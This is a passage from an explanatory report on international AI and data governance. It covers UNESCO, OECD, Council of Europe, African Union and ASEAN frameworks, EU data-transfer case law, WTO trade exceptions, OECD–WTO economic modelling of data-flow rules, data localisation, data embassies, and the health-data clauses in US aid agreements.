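The recommendation also contains a rule that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments with large surveillance programmes still adopted the recommendation. They may have read the rule narrowly or not expected anyone to hold them to a voluntary text, so unanimous adoption is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

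### Readiness assessments

UNESCO's readiness assessment also helps governments find out what stops them from applying the recommendation. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission that more than 70 countries were carrying out the assessment in late 2025. Each assessment examines a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure, and includes a national consultation. India's assessment drew on more than 600 people and organizations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

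The published findings mostly describe local circumstances. Chile's ministries had trouble coordinating data sharing. In Senegal, farming and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in rural areas and in local languages. In Kenya, 17 percent of people in the countryside were connected to the internet, compared with 44 percent in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found no finished national strategy and some fragmentation among institutions.

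These facts support the view that many countries want similar things but lack the means. The method can't test that view, though, because it treats the recommendation as the goal. UNESCO places each country on a "readiness trajectory", and a country that disagreed with part of the goal might simply look unready.

### Flexible wording and optional duties

None of the OECD's ten clauses mentions culture or custom. They allow for variation through phrases such as "appropriate to the context" and "where feasible and useful". For instance, a bank that refuses a mortgage owes its customer a fuller explanation than a music service that recommends a song. This flexibility applies to circumstances and does not entitle a country to decide that its people have no interest in explanations, although no court would stop a government that did.

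The OECD also asks governments to make their rules "interoperable", meaning a system can comply with several sets of rules even though they differ. Shared definitions help. For example, the OECD and the Council of Europe both describe AI systems as varying in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Countries that agree on what counts as an AI system can attach different duties to it without confusing those who must comply.

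The Council of Europe's convention distinguishes more sharply between public and private actors. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a record kept by the Dutch government, includes three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

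A company could therefore have duties under the convention in Norway that it does not have in Ukraine. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the convention's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it. Culture is an unlikely reason, since nobody has suggested that Norwegians and Ukrainians hold different moral views about companies. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal coverage, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, a gap that may matter more to dissidents.

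The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and no other ratification, so on that record four more parties must ratify the convention before it binds anyone.

### The African Union and ASEAN texts

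The African Union's governments endorsed their AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. DFS Ethiopia Hub's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists "Local First" among the strategy's principles, alongside human rights and dignity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* explains that the strategy asks each member state to write rules adapted to local conditions but founded on human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. This order of priority is much the same as UNESCO's.

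Its list of risks is more distinctive. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are. As *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes, the African strategy sorts risks by what they damage:

- the environment, for example through electronic waste or data centres that threaten water supplies;
- people affected by a particular system, through bias or poor data protection;
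- the structure of society, including jobs, gender equality and access to AI;
- African values, through misinformation, the loss of native knowledge, or attacks on human rights and democracy.

A harmless chatbot whose data centre drains a town's reservoir would count as a risk under the African scheme but hardly at all under the European one. The African scheme thus adapts a common framework by adding to it. Its last category is also evidence against the idea that human rights are foreign to Africa, since the governments listed attacks on those rights as a threat to African values.

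ASEAN published its AI guide in February 2024. It contains seven principles for companies, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and a method for judging how much human oversight a system needs. According to Reuters, ASEAN's draft asked companies to take cultural differences into account and, unlike the EU's law, included no category of unacceptable risk. EU officials had been touring Asian capitals to promote rules closer to their own. ASEAN's members include democracies, monarchies, one-party states and a military regime, so a text they could all accept was unlikely to settle many questions. But because the guide is voluntary and written for companies, it leaves decisions about local differences to them rather than to local communities. If an American bank uses AI to assess borrowers in Manila, a compliance officer in New York may decide what Filipino culture requires.

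### How EU data law reaches abroad

None of these texts has forced a foreign government to change its laws. EU data protection law has come closer, because access to Europeans' data depends on it. The GDPR applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It also follows the data. If a hospital in Lyon wants a company in another country to analyse its scans, it has to work through these steps:

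1. The starting point is a ban. Nobody may send personal data out of the EU unless the GDPR provides a route.
2. The easiest route is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission looks at the country's laws, its respect for human rights, its regulator and the powers of its police and spies.
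3. Without such a decision, the hospital can sign a contract that binds the foreign company to European standards. It must also check whether local law would let the company keep its promises.
4. If neither route works, a few narrow exceptions remain, such as a patient's explicit consent to a particular transfer after a warning about the risks.

In a case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice decided how well a foreign country must protect personal data sent there from the EU. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The transfers relied on a decision from 2000 approving American companies that promised to follow the "Safe Harbour" privacy principles. The court struck that decision down in 2015. It held that a foreign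 country's protection need not be identical to the EU's but must be "essentially equivalent". It also held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of people's communications would violate the essence of the right to privacy.

Under this test, countries must achieve a set result but can choose how. This resembles Ess's pros hen pluralism, but only the Commission and the court in Luxembourg judge whether a foreign practice meets the norm. A country whose practice falls short can only change its law or lose the easy route for data transfers.

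The Commission approved a replacement called Privacy Shield in 2016, and Schrems challenged transfers to the United States again. In 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield too, because American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent court to complain to. They could complain only to an ombudsperson, who could not bind the intelligence agencies. The court let companies keep using standard contracts, but only where the contracts provided real protection. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transferring data under contracts that did not provide that protection.

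Transfers to the United States now depend on a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. President Biden issued an order in 2022 that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The Commission adopted an adequacy decision in July 2023, which covers only American companies that certify that they follow the framework's rules. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, arguing among other things that the review court was not independent. He lost in September 2025, which left transfers to certified companies lawful.

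The framework is still fragile. The General Court judged American law as it stood in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of a board that oversees the surveillance programmes. A later president can also revoke Biden's order. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which struck down both earlier arrangements and has the final decision on this one.

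The EU can also negotiate an adaptation. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in 2019 after adding special rules for data from Europe. These required Japanese companies to treat a European customer's sexual orientation or trade-union membership as sensitive, although Japan's general law did not list either as sensitive. The arrangement preserved Japan's authority over its own people's data, but it gave Europeans better protection in Japan than some Japanese people had.

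### The Brussels effect

Other countries often adopt EU rules without any treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It works partly through companies. The EU is too large a market for most global firms to leave, and if its rules are the strictest, a firm may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run separate systems. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. The firms then have a reason to lobby for similar laws at home, where competitors that don't follow EU rules have lower costs. Governments may also copy EU law because they admire it or hope for an adequacy decision.

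The effect is weaker when a company can separate its users cheaply. In the same year as Microsoft's announcement, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts under American law, which left them with a weaker claim to European protection than Europeans using the same app.

Some countries have borrowed the EU's methods as well as its rules. The African Union's binding data protection treaty, in force since 2023, restricts data transfers from its members to countries without adequate protection. The treaty dates from 2014, so it draws more on the EU's earlier privacy directive than on the GDPR.

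Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* warn that EU-style laws may fit poorer countries badly because their social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement differ from the EU's. Enforcing the GDPR often means applying general standards case by case, such as whether a company's "legitimate interests" outweigh those of the people whose data it uses. That takes lawyers, engineers and courts that can handle appeals. A regulator with thirty staff might do more good with a simple rule, such as a ban on lending apps reading borrowers' contacts.

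Weak enforcement would also harm a locally drafted law, so it is a reason not to copy a foreign law only if the copied law would need more enforcement. Local drafting doesn't guarantee a better law either. According to the same chapter, a Nigerian AI bill covers many of the usual principles but lacks risk levels and technical specifications, and it doesn't address sustainability or inclusive growth.

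Kenya shows that a borrowed law can work. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 closely follows the GDPR. In 2023, the authorities suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned Kenyans' irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. In 2025, the High Court ordered the company behind it to delete the scans because it had not obtained valid consent or properly assessed the risks. One case does not show that the law protects most Kenyans, but their government used a European idea of consent against a foreign company, which is hard to describe as Europe imposing its norms.

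### How trade law tests local morals

A government that adopts an unusual data rule may have to defend it to its trading partners. Under the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), countries promise to open particular services to foreign suppliers. In *International Trade Law and Data Ethics*, Mishra argues that the agreement's general exceptions can cover many data rules that countries adopt on ethical grounds.

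Suppose that a country orders health apps to store all patient records on local servers. This is data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside a country. The government explains that its people consider it wrong for foreigners to hold information about the sick. A foreign app company persuades its own government to complain, since only states can bring a case. A WTO panel would go through roughly these steps:

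1. **Did the country promise to open this service?** If not, it can often restrict foreign suppliers as it likes.
2. **Does the rule break the promise?** It may do so by shutting foreign companies out or by treating them worse than local ones.
3. **Does the rule serve a permitted aim?** Article XIV allows measures to protect public morals, as well as measures to enforce other lawful rules, including laws on the privacy of individuals.
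4. **Is the rule necessary?** The panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the rule contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. It then asks whether a less restrictive alternative, such as encryption with the keys held locally, would do the job.
5. **Does the country apply the rule fairly?** It must not discriminate arbitrarily or use the rule as cover for protecting its own companies.

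In the leading case on public morals, Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that the United States was blocking its online casinos. A WTO panel defined public morals as standards of right and wrong that a community or nation maintains, and accepted that countries may set them according to their own values. On appeal, the Appellate Body found in 2005 that the American bans were necessary to protect morals. But it also found that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

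China lost at an earlier step in 2009, in a dispute over imported books, films and music. It argued that only approved state-owned importers could be trusted to screen out immoral content. The WTO did not question China's right to screen, but it found the restriction unnecessary because the government could do the screening itself without closing the import business to foreign companies.

Under trade law, therefore, each country may choose its own morals but should act on them consistently. Like Onuma's check for hypocrisy, this test can miss harmful policies that a government sincerely supports. A panel might object if a government kept health data at home to enrich a local cloud company while letting that company sell the data abroad. It would have no reason to object if the government sincerely wanted the data nearby so that it could watch its citizens, provided that the rule was the least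 restrictive way to serve an accepted aim. Human rights law has to address that kind of surveillance.

Mishra also thinks panels would find it hard to tell a moral rule from a protectionist one or to identify the least restrictive option, because countries disagree about what ethical data use requires and their frameworks keep changing. Panels could look to technical standards and international norms on data ethics for help. If they did, non-binding texts such as the OECD's principles could influence binding decisions. However, a losing government can currently avoid many of those decisions by appealing, which leaves the case unresolved because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019.

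The exceptions suit states better than Indigenous peoples. The privacy exception covers "individuals", and Mishra notes that whether personal privacy includes group privacy is debatable. A rule like OCAP, which protects a First Nation even from findings that don't identify any of its members, might have to rely on the public morals exception instead, and a national government would have to argue the case. In 2021, New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the state has broken its founding treaty with the Māori, examined the digital trade rules in a Pacific trade agreement. It found that the government had failed to protect Māori interests in their data, and that the agreement's exceptions were not enough to make up for this.

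### Diplomatic positions in 2026

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, said that AI "should not erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations" or the uniqueness of national cultures, according to the official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He also said that "humanity's common values" must shape the values of AI. Xi called for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the UN, and announced that a new World AI Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai.

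Xi affirms values that everyone shares, so this is not relativism. But "common values" has a particular meaning in Chinese politics. When Xi introduced the phrase at the UN in 2015, he listed peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Two years earlier, an internal Communist Party document had warned officials against "universal values", which it associated with Western attempts to weaken the party's rule. Other governments could sign Xi's list without agreeing on what any of the six words requires. The conference speech also refers to the cultures "of different countries", which leaves open what happens when a people within a country disagrees with its government. DigiChina, whose *Forum* published specialists' analysis of the speech, describes the conference as a venue for China to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

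The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves out the sentence about diversity and keeps the one about common values. Summaries drop many things, so this is weak evidence of what China considers more important.

Ding Yihao (2026), a Chinese professor at a school of Marxism, proposes a clearer division between global and local norms in *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理* ("Jointly advancing the global governance of AI ethics"). Ding argues that identical rules cannot cover every country and situation, but that national differences do not excuse anyone from basic ethics. He wants common minimum standards of human dignity, fairness and safety, with flexible rules beyond them. The article appeared in *Guangming Daily*, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, but it is one professor's view, not government policy. His argument resembles Wong's warning about culture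 as an excuse, except that Ding does not explain who would decide whether a government had failed to meet the minimum standards.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants someone outside national governments to do at least part of that job. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

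On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The OECD's drafters used similar wording so that a bank and a music service could owe their customers different explanations. In the Paris Call, it may let a company decide that outside testing of its own model is inappropriate.

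## What economic models say about divided data rules

Phrases such as "where appropriate" let governments sign the same text and keep different rules. Companies that work in several countries then have to follow each country's rules. Economists can estimate what this costs, which helps a community see what it gives up by setting its own rules, although it may have good reasons to do so.

### How differing rules raise costs

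Suppose the company behind the health app sells it in five countries. It needs legal advice, a privacy notice and perhaps a separate consent screen for each. If one country forbids medical records to leave, the company cannot combine them with records from the other four, and its software may fail to detect a disease that is rare everywhere. If another country requires local storage, the company must rent servers there. It also has to guess which rules will last. In 2020, businesses that relied on Privacy Shield to send data to the United States lost that legal basis without a grace period.

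Much of this work costs about the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million, so it is harder on small firms. The effects also reach data that a law does not cover, because a firm that can't easily separate out its personal data may end up handling all its data under the strictest rule. In a questionnaire for the OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), 70 percent of responding businesses said that separating their data by type or country of origin would be costly.

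A simple count shows why people look for common rules. If 20 countries each have their own regime and negotiate in pairs, the number of arrangements they need is:

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

If they agree on one shared baseline instead, each country joins once, which makes 20. With 40 countries, the figures are 780 and 40.

This count is incomplete. Most pairs of countries exchange little data and may never negotiate, and companies can often rely on standard contracts where governments have no agreement. All 20 countries must accept a shared text, whereas any two can make their own agreement without waiting for the others. However, an adequacy decision covers transfers in only one direction, so mutual recognition among 20 countries would take 380 decisions. The count also doesn't measure how good the rules are, since a baseline that let fathers consent for their adult daughters would need the same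 20 signatures as one that did not.

### How the OECD–WTO model works

Economists have usually treated data regulation as a cost to trade. The OECD and WTO economists added a benefit: people may buy more from a foreign company if they trust it with their data. They sorted rules on sending data abroad into four classes, and a country can use different classes for different kinds of data:

- no regulation, often in very poor countries that have no privacy law;
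- open safeguards, where companies choose how to protect the data and remain liable for what happens to it;
- pre-authorised safeguards, where a public authority approves destinations or contracts in advance, as the EU does;
- ad hoc authorisation, where officials approve transfers case by case.

The OECD and WTO then asked businesses what such rules cost, using the *OECD WTO Questionnaire on data flows*. They told firms that the answers would help design policies that let data cross borders with "trust", which may have attracted firms that already wanted such policies. The questionnaire was online for about five weeks in 2022 and drew 85 full responses from 32 economies. Of these, 25 came from Japan and nine from the United States. Three-quarters of the responses came from larger firms.

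On average, respondents thought open safeguards would raise their data management costs by 9.5 percent, pre-authorised safeguards by 11 percent and prohibitions by 19.5 percent. Since data management made up 11 percent of their expenses on average, an 11 percent rise in data management costs would add about 1.2 percent to a typical firm's total costs. About 55 percent of respondents thought safeguards could increase sales through greater trust. The average estimated increase was 13.5 percent for open safeguards and 12.5 percent for pre-authorised ones. About a third said they did not know.

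For the first channel, trade costs, the economists used trade statistics. They estimated how much a country's exports fall as its score rises on an OECD index of barriers to digital trade. Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026), presenting the model in slides with the same title, convert this into a rise in costs:

cost increase = exp(−β × ΔD / θ) − 1

Here β is the estimated negative effect of the index on exports, ΔD is the change in the index, and θ measures how strongly trade responds to costs. A move from safeguards to ad hoc authorisation raises the index by 0.04. If β were −10 and θ were 4, costs would rise by exp(0.1) − 1, or 10.5 percent. The actual estimates ranged from 1.6 percent for computer equipment to 23 percent for some business services.

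The second channel is trust. The economists multiplied the estimated changes in trade costs by the ratio of expected sales gains to expected cost increases in the questionnaire, then converted the result into a change in how much customers are willing to pay. They did not survey customers, so the trust effect rests on managers' guesses about them. Any error in the estimated trade costs also carries over into the trust effect.

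Finally, they entered both changes into the WTO's Global Trade Model, a computer model of the world economy in which a higher cost in one industry affects prices, output and trade in the others.

### The four scenarios

The economists compared four possible futures with the existing rules.

| Scenario | Trade costs | Trust | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country abolishes its rules on data flows | −2.31% | −3.35% | −0.91% | −2.12% |
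| Every country adopts open or pre-authorised safeguards | −1.54% | +1.50% | +1.77% | +3.60% |
| Rival geopolitical blocs restrict data flows to each other | +1.40% | −0.79% | −0.94% | −1.76% |
| Every country restricts data flows to all others | +6.90% | −3.46% | −4.53% | −8.45% |

The first result, that the world is richer with data regulation than without it, is the most surprising and the least secure. Abolishing regulation would raise world GDP by 1.28 percent through its effect on trade costs, but the loss of trust would lower it by 2.19 percentage points, leaving a net fall of 0.91 percent. If the true trust effect were a little over 40 percent smaller, and the results changed in proportion, the net fall would disappear. The result therefore depends on what a small group of mostly large firms expected to happen to their sales.

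The gain from safeguards depends less on the trust effect, because average trade costs also fall in that scenario. Without the trust effect, there would probably still be a gain, but a smaller one.

For the third scenario, the economists sorted countries by their UN voting records into one bloc closer to the United States, one closer to China and a non-aligned group. The loss is much smaller than under full restriction because data still moves within each bloc and to non-aligned countries. Governments also already restrict many transfers between the blocs, so there is less left to lose. Other economists have put the cost of a general split between such blocs at 5 or 7 percent of GDP, but those estimates include tariffs and other trade barriers, so they are not estimates for data rules.

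### Why poorer countries gain more

If every country adopted safeguards, GDP would rise by about 5 percent in low-income economies and 4.3 percent in lower-middle-income ones, but by only 0.5 percent in high-income ones. Most rich countries already have safeguards, so they benefit mainly from growth elsewhere. Poorer countries more often have either no data law or very strict controls. Those with strict controls would gain from both lower trade costs and greater trust. Those with no law would face higher costs, but in the model the benefits of greater trust outweigh them.

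Lower-middle-income economies gain 0.2 percent when rival blocs restrict data, because many belong to neither bloc and pick up trade that the blocs lose with each other. That gain is small compared with 4.3 percent, so their governments still have an economic reason to prefer common safeguards.

These gains depend on customers trusting a country's safeguards as soon as it adopts them. A law that nobody enforces would probably earn less trust, and the model does not include the cost of running a regulator. Kenya's action against Worldcoin may have earned more trust than its statute alone, but it required officials, lawyers and a working court.

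The OECD and WTO also suggest that poorer countries that restrict data to build their own technology industries may be hurting themselves. They acknowledge that the model leaves out two reasons such a policy might work. A protected firm may become cheaper to run as it grows, and its service may become more useful as more people join. The model therefore cannot show whether a government is wrong to keep data at home for these reasons.

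The economists acknowledge other limits. The trade data dates from 2017, and the scenarios are hypothetical and not meant to measure the exact cost of current rules. Andrenelli and colleagues call the work a "first stab" that needs better measures of trust. Some figures also vary within the same publication. For example, the loss for high-income countries under no regulation is over 2 percent in the summary but about 1.5 percent in the detailed results. The direction and rough size of the results are therefore more useful than the exact figures.

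### Restrictive rules and different rules

The model measures how restrictive data rules are, not how much they differ. The OECD's index gives open and pre-authorised safeguards the same score. Twenty countries with different privacy laws would therefore have the same trade costs in the model as twenty with identical laws, as long as all the laws were equally open. The model leaves out much of the duplicate compliance that a shared baseline is supposed to remove.

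In the scenario behind the 1.77 percent gain, countries with open or pre-authorised safeguards keep them, and only countries with no regulation or with case-by-case approval have to change. The gain comes from moderate rules, which need not be uniform, so a pluralist could cite it as readily as a universalist.

The scenarios also leave out the moral content of data ethics standards. They cover whether data may cross a border, but not what people may do with it on either side. If New York stopped counting applicants by race, or France started counting employees by race, no number in the table would change. Two countries could both have pre-authorised safeguards even if one allowed the household account and the other banned it.

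GDP is a poor guide to such questions. If a company secretly sold patients' records and nobody found out, measured output might rise, because trust increases sales even when it is mistaken. A community may also accept a lower income to keep a norm it values, as people do when they close their shops on a holy day. An estimate of the lost income would help its members decide whether to keep the norm, but it would not show that the norm was wrong.

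### Data localisation

Localisation is the most direct way for a government to keep control of data. Researchers at the OECD counted 100 localisation measures in 40 countries in early 2023, and more than two-thirds of them also prohibited transfers abroad. The number kept rising in 2024. Many measures apply to specific sectors, such as banking, telecommunications or cloud computing, and only 14 percent directly target personal data.

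Governments give several reasons for data localisation. They want to keep the data under their own privacy rules, let auditors and regulators inspect it, and make it harder for foreign spies and hackers to reach. Some want their own security services to have access. Others want local firms to benefit from the data first. The measures also vary. Sweden requires businesses to keep accounting information in the country for seven years but lets them send copies abroad. Australia keeps electronic health records in the country but lets patients and registered doctors open them overseas. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" in China.

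OECD and WTO estimated what would happen if every country followed the same policy.

| Policy | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| No localisation | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| Companies keep a local copy of data but may send it abroad | +0.04% | +0.19% |
| Local storage and a ban on transfers in finance, telecommunications and ICT services | −0.56% | −0.95% |
| Local storage and a ban on transfers in all sectors | −4.63% | −8.49% |

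Requiring local copies of data everywhere would raise GDP because countries with stricter rules would have to relax them, and the gain from this slightly outweighs the cost to countries that have no such rules now. Extra storage is fairly cheap, and nearly all the damage comes from forbidding data to leave the country.

The economists did not include any trust benefit from localisation itself, partly because the location of data does not determine whether anyone protects it, and partly because few firms saw a benefit. About 43 percent of respondents said local storage does not improve privacy or security, and only about 30 percent thought it could. Firms that pay for local servers are not neutral, but the Belfer Center's *Sovereignty and Data Localization* also concludes that localisation does not improve security and does more harm than good.

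Which company stores data can matter more for foreign surveillance than where the data is stored. Under a 2018 law, American authorities can order an American cloud provider to hand over data that it controls on servers abroad. If a ministry moves its records from Virginia to an American company's data centre in its own capital, American courts can still reach them. The move also makes the records easier for the country's own police to seize, which is a serious drawback for dissidents.

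Still, physical possession of data can give weak parties some leverage, which is why First Nations included it in OCAP. An average effect on world trade is little help in judging whether they were right to include it.

### Encryption keys and audit logs

Wong, Ng and Reynolds, who work on digital policy at the World Bank, advise governments to define the outcomes they want and weigh the trade-offs before they choose a sovereignty policy. This is good advice for localisation, because its goals can often be met in other ways. If a tax office needs to inspect accounts, for example, a law can require access to them without specifying where they are stored. New Zealand lets firms keep business records abroad if they meet conditions on access and integrity. The EU forbids its members to impose localisation on non-personal data within the Union, but requires firms to give the authorities access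 to that data.

If a government fears that foreigners will read its citizens' data, local control of encryption keys may work better than local servers. A hospital can encrypt its records before sending them to a foreign cloud company and keep the key at home. If a foreign court orders the company to hand over the records, it can supply only the encrypted versions. The hospital still gets cheaper storage, and a fire in its own building won't destroy the records, as long as it keeps a safe copy of the key.

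This arrangement works well for storage but less well for analysis, since software generally needs to unscramble records to learn from them. One answer is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the cloud company cannot normally read, though the hospital then has to trust the chip's maker.

Audit logs address a different danger by recording who opened a file, when, and what they did with it. A log cannot stop an employee from reading a neighbour's test results, but it can help the hospital prove that the employee read them, as long as the employee cannot edit the log and somebody checks it. Neither keys nor logs would help the 24-year-old woman if the household account gave her father the key.

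### Data embassies

Some governments now want to store data abroad and keep it under their own law. In a data embassy, a country places critical records, such as its population and business registers, on servers in another country, which agrees that the first country's law will still apply to them. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up the first one. If an invader occupied Estonia, the Estonian government could in principle use these records to keep working from exile.

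Supporters want to extend the idea to AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a May paper with the consultancy Bain & Company, proposes a global framework for what it calls digital embassies. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), the framework covers how governments should classify data, log access to it, use confidential computing and leave an arrangement. These conditions are sensible because Estonia could not tell from a treaty alone whether someone in Luxembourg had copied its files.

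The Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, a critical essay from August 2026, calls the data embassy model a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia, and airports and a stock market stopped working. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, also in the region, still want to host other countries' data. A host's promise to respect foreign law does not protect a data centre from attack. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping copies in several countries, but each new host requires another agreement and more people to trust.

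The essay also criticises data embassies for leaving governments dependent on foreign suppliers. Microsoft helped Estonia assess whether its plan would work, and Saudi Arabia is relying on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. How much this matters depends on what a government fears. Estonia mainly fears Russia, so it may reasonably accept help from an American company. A government that wants independence from the United States would gain little by moving its records to a Saudi data centre that runs on American chips and software.

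A data embassy protects a state's authority over its records. An Indigenous people that disagrees with the state about its health data would have no more control over that data if it were stored in Luxembourg than if it were stored in the national capital.

### Trade talks in 2026

The WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce has come closest to a shared baseline for digital trade. Its 67 participants, about 40 percent of WTO members, would have needed 2,211 bilateral agreements to achieve the same thing. But the agreement does not settle the main issue, whether countries must let data flow freely and avoid localisation. Negotiators left out general commitments on this after the United States withdrew its support for such rules in 2023.

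Even this narrower agreement is not part of WTO rules, because adding it requires the consent of all members. In March 2026, the participants announced interim arrangements to use it among themselves, with WTO staff providing support and the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, keeping the ratifications. The Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the dispute that followed in July. Pakistan reportedly had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected that its supporters were using WTO institutions without members' consent. The United States insisted that it was "not a WTO agreement". The dispute was largely about authority, and the governments might have agreed on the content.

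In October, the United States criticized Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the deposit of the agreement and the EU defended her, according to the Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the meeting reached no decisions, including on the lapsed ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Participants are going ahead with the agreement anyway. Switzerland opened a public consultation on it on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (2026).

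Outside the WTO, the United States both promotes and restricts cross-border data flows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Transfers, Localization & Sovereignty* (2026) describes the country as "insistently pushing" the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which companies are certified as meeting shared privacy standards. The rules offer other governments an alternative to localisation, and they suit American cloud companies, which lose business when countries keep data at home. The United States also limits some transfers of sensitive data to countries it regards as adversaries, for national security reasons. China, meanwhile, is starting a regional system for free data flows. Both powers therefore want data to move freely among their partners, and the American limits on transfers to adversaries are a partial version of the bloc scenario that the OECD and WTO economists modelled.

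## Technology transfer between places with different standards

When a data or AI system moves to another country, the standards there may differ from those its engineers worked under. Its owner can withhold it or alter it. If the owner does neither, the system may fit its new setting badly, or its users may get weaker protection than people in its home country. Datasets often move the other way, from poorer countries to richer ones, and the same four outcomes are possible.

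### A product withheld from Europe

In June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, but said that iPhone and iPad users in the European Union would not get it with that year's system updates. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, regulators had accepted none of the company's proposals for supporting other companies' assistants safely. The EU blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Nicolas's *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (2026) reports that some critics suspected Apple of using the delay to pressure the EU.

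Competition law explains this dispute better than a clash between European and American values does. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, and the GDPR protects Mac users as much as iPhone users, so European privacy norms cannot explain why Apple treated the devices differently. The competition law can, because its duties to support rivals cover the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not of Macs. Apple's argument has an ethical element, since a badly designed rival assistant might expose people's messages, but both sides say they want to protect users.

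A 2023 case in Italy comes closer to an ethical dispute. Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with three improvements: clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

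### The clauses that Zambia removed

After dismantling USAID, its main aid agency, the United States began negotiating health agreements directly with other governments. The Center for Policy Impact's *Extractive Bilateralism* counts 34 countries that had signed by 1 July 2026, 25 of them in Africa. The United States pays for part of their health care, including treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and the governments promise to increase their own spending.

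At least nine African governments have also agreed to send the United States health data and biological specimens within five days of a request, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026). The US government can pass these to up to ten American organizations outside government, which the agreements do not name. If one of these organizations develops a treatment, the country that supplied the data must pay for it and wait until the United States has met its own needs.

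Some governments refused. *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article for China's state news agency, quotes the head of Ghana's data protection commission, who objected that American organizations could have used the country's data without its prior approval. The agency has an interest in criticizing American aid, but the official spoke on the record. Zimbabwe rejected its agreement in February, complaining that it would supply the raw materials for discoveries with no assurance of receiving the results.

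Zambia held out, and the two governments removed the clauses on patient data and specimens before signing in October. The United States will contribute $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million (Zimba, 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). Zimbabwe had made much the same objection, but the United States ended all its health aid to Zimbabwe in September.

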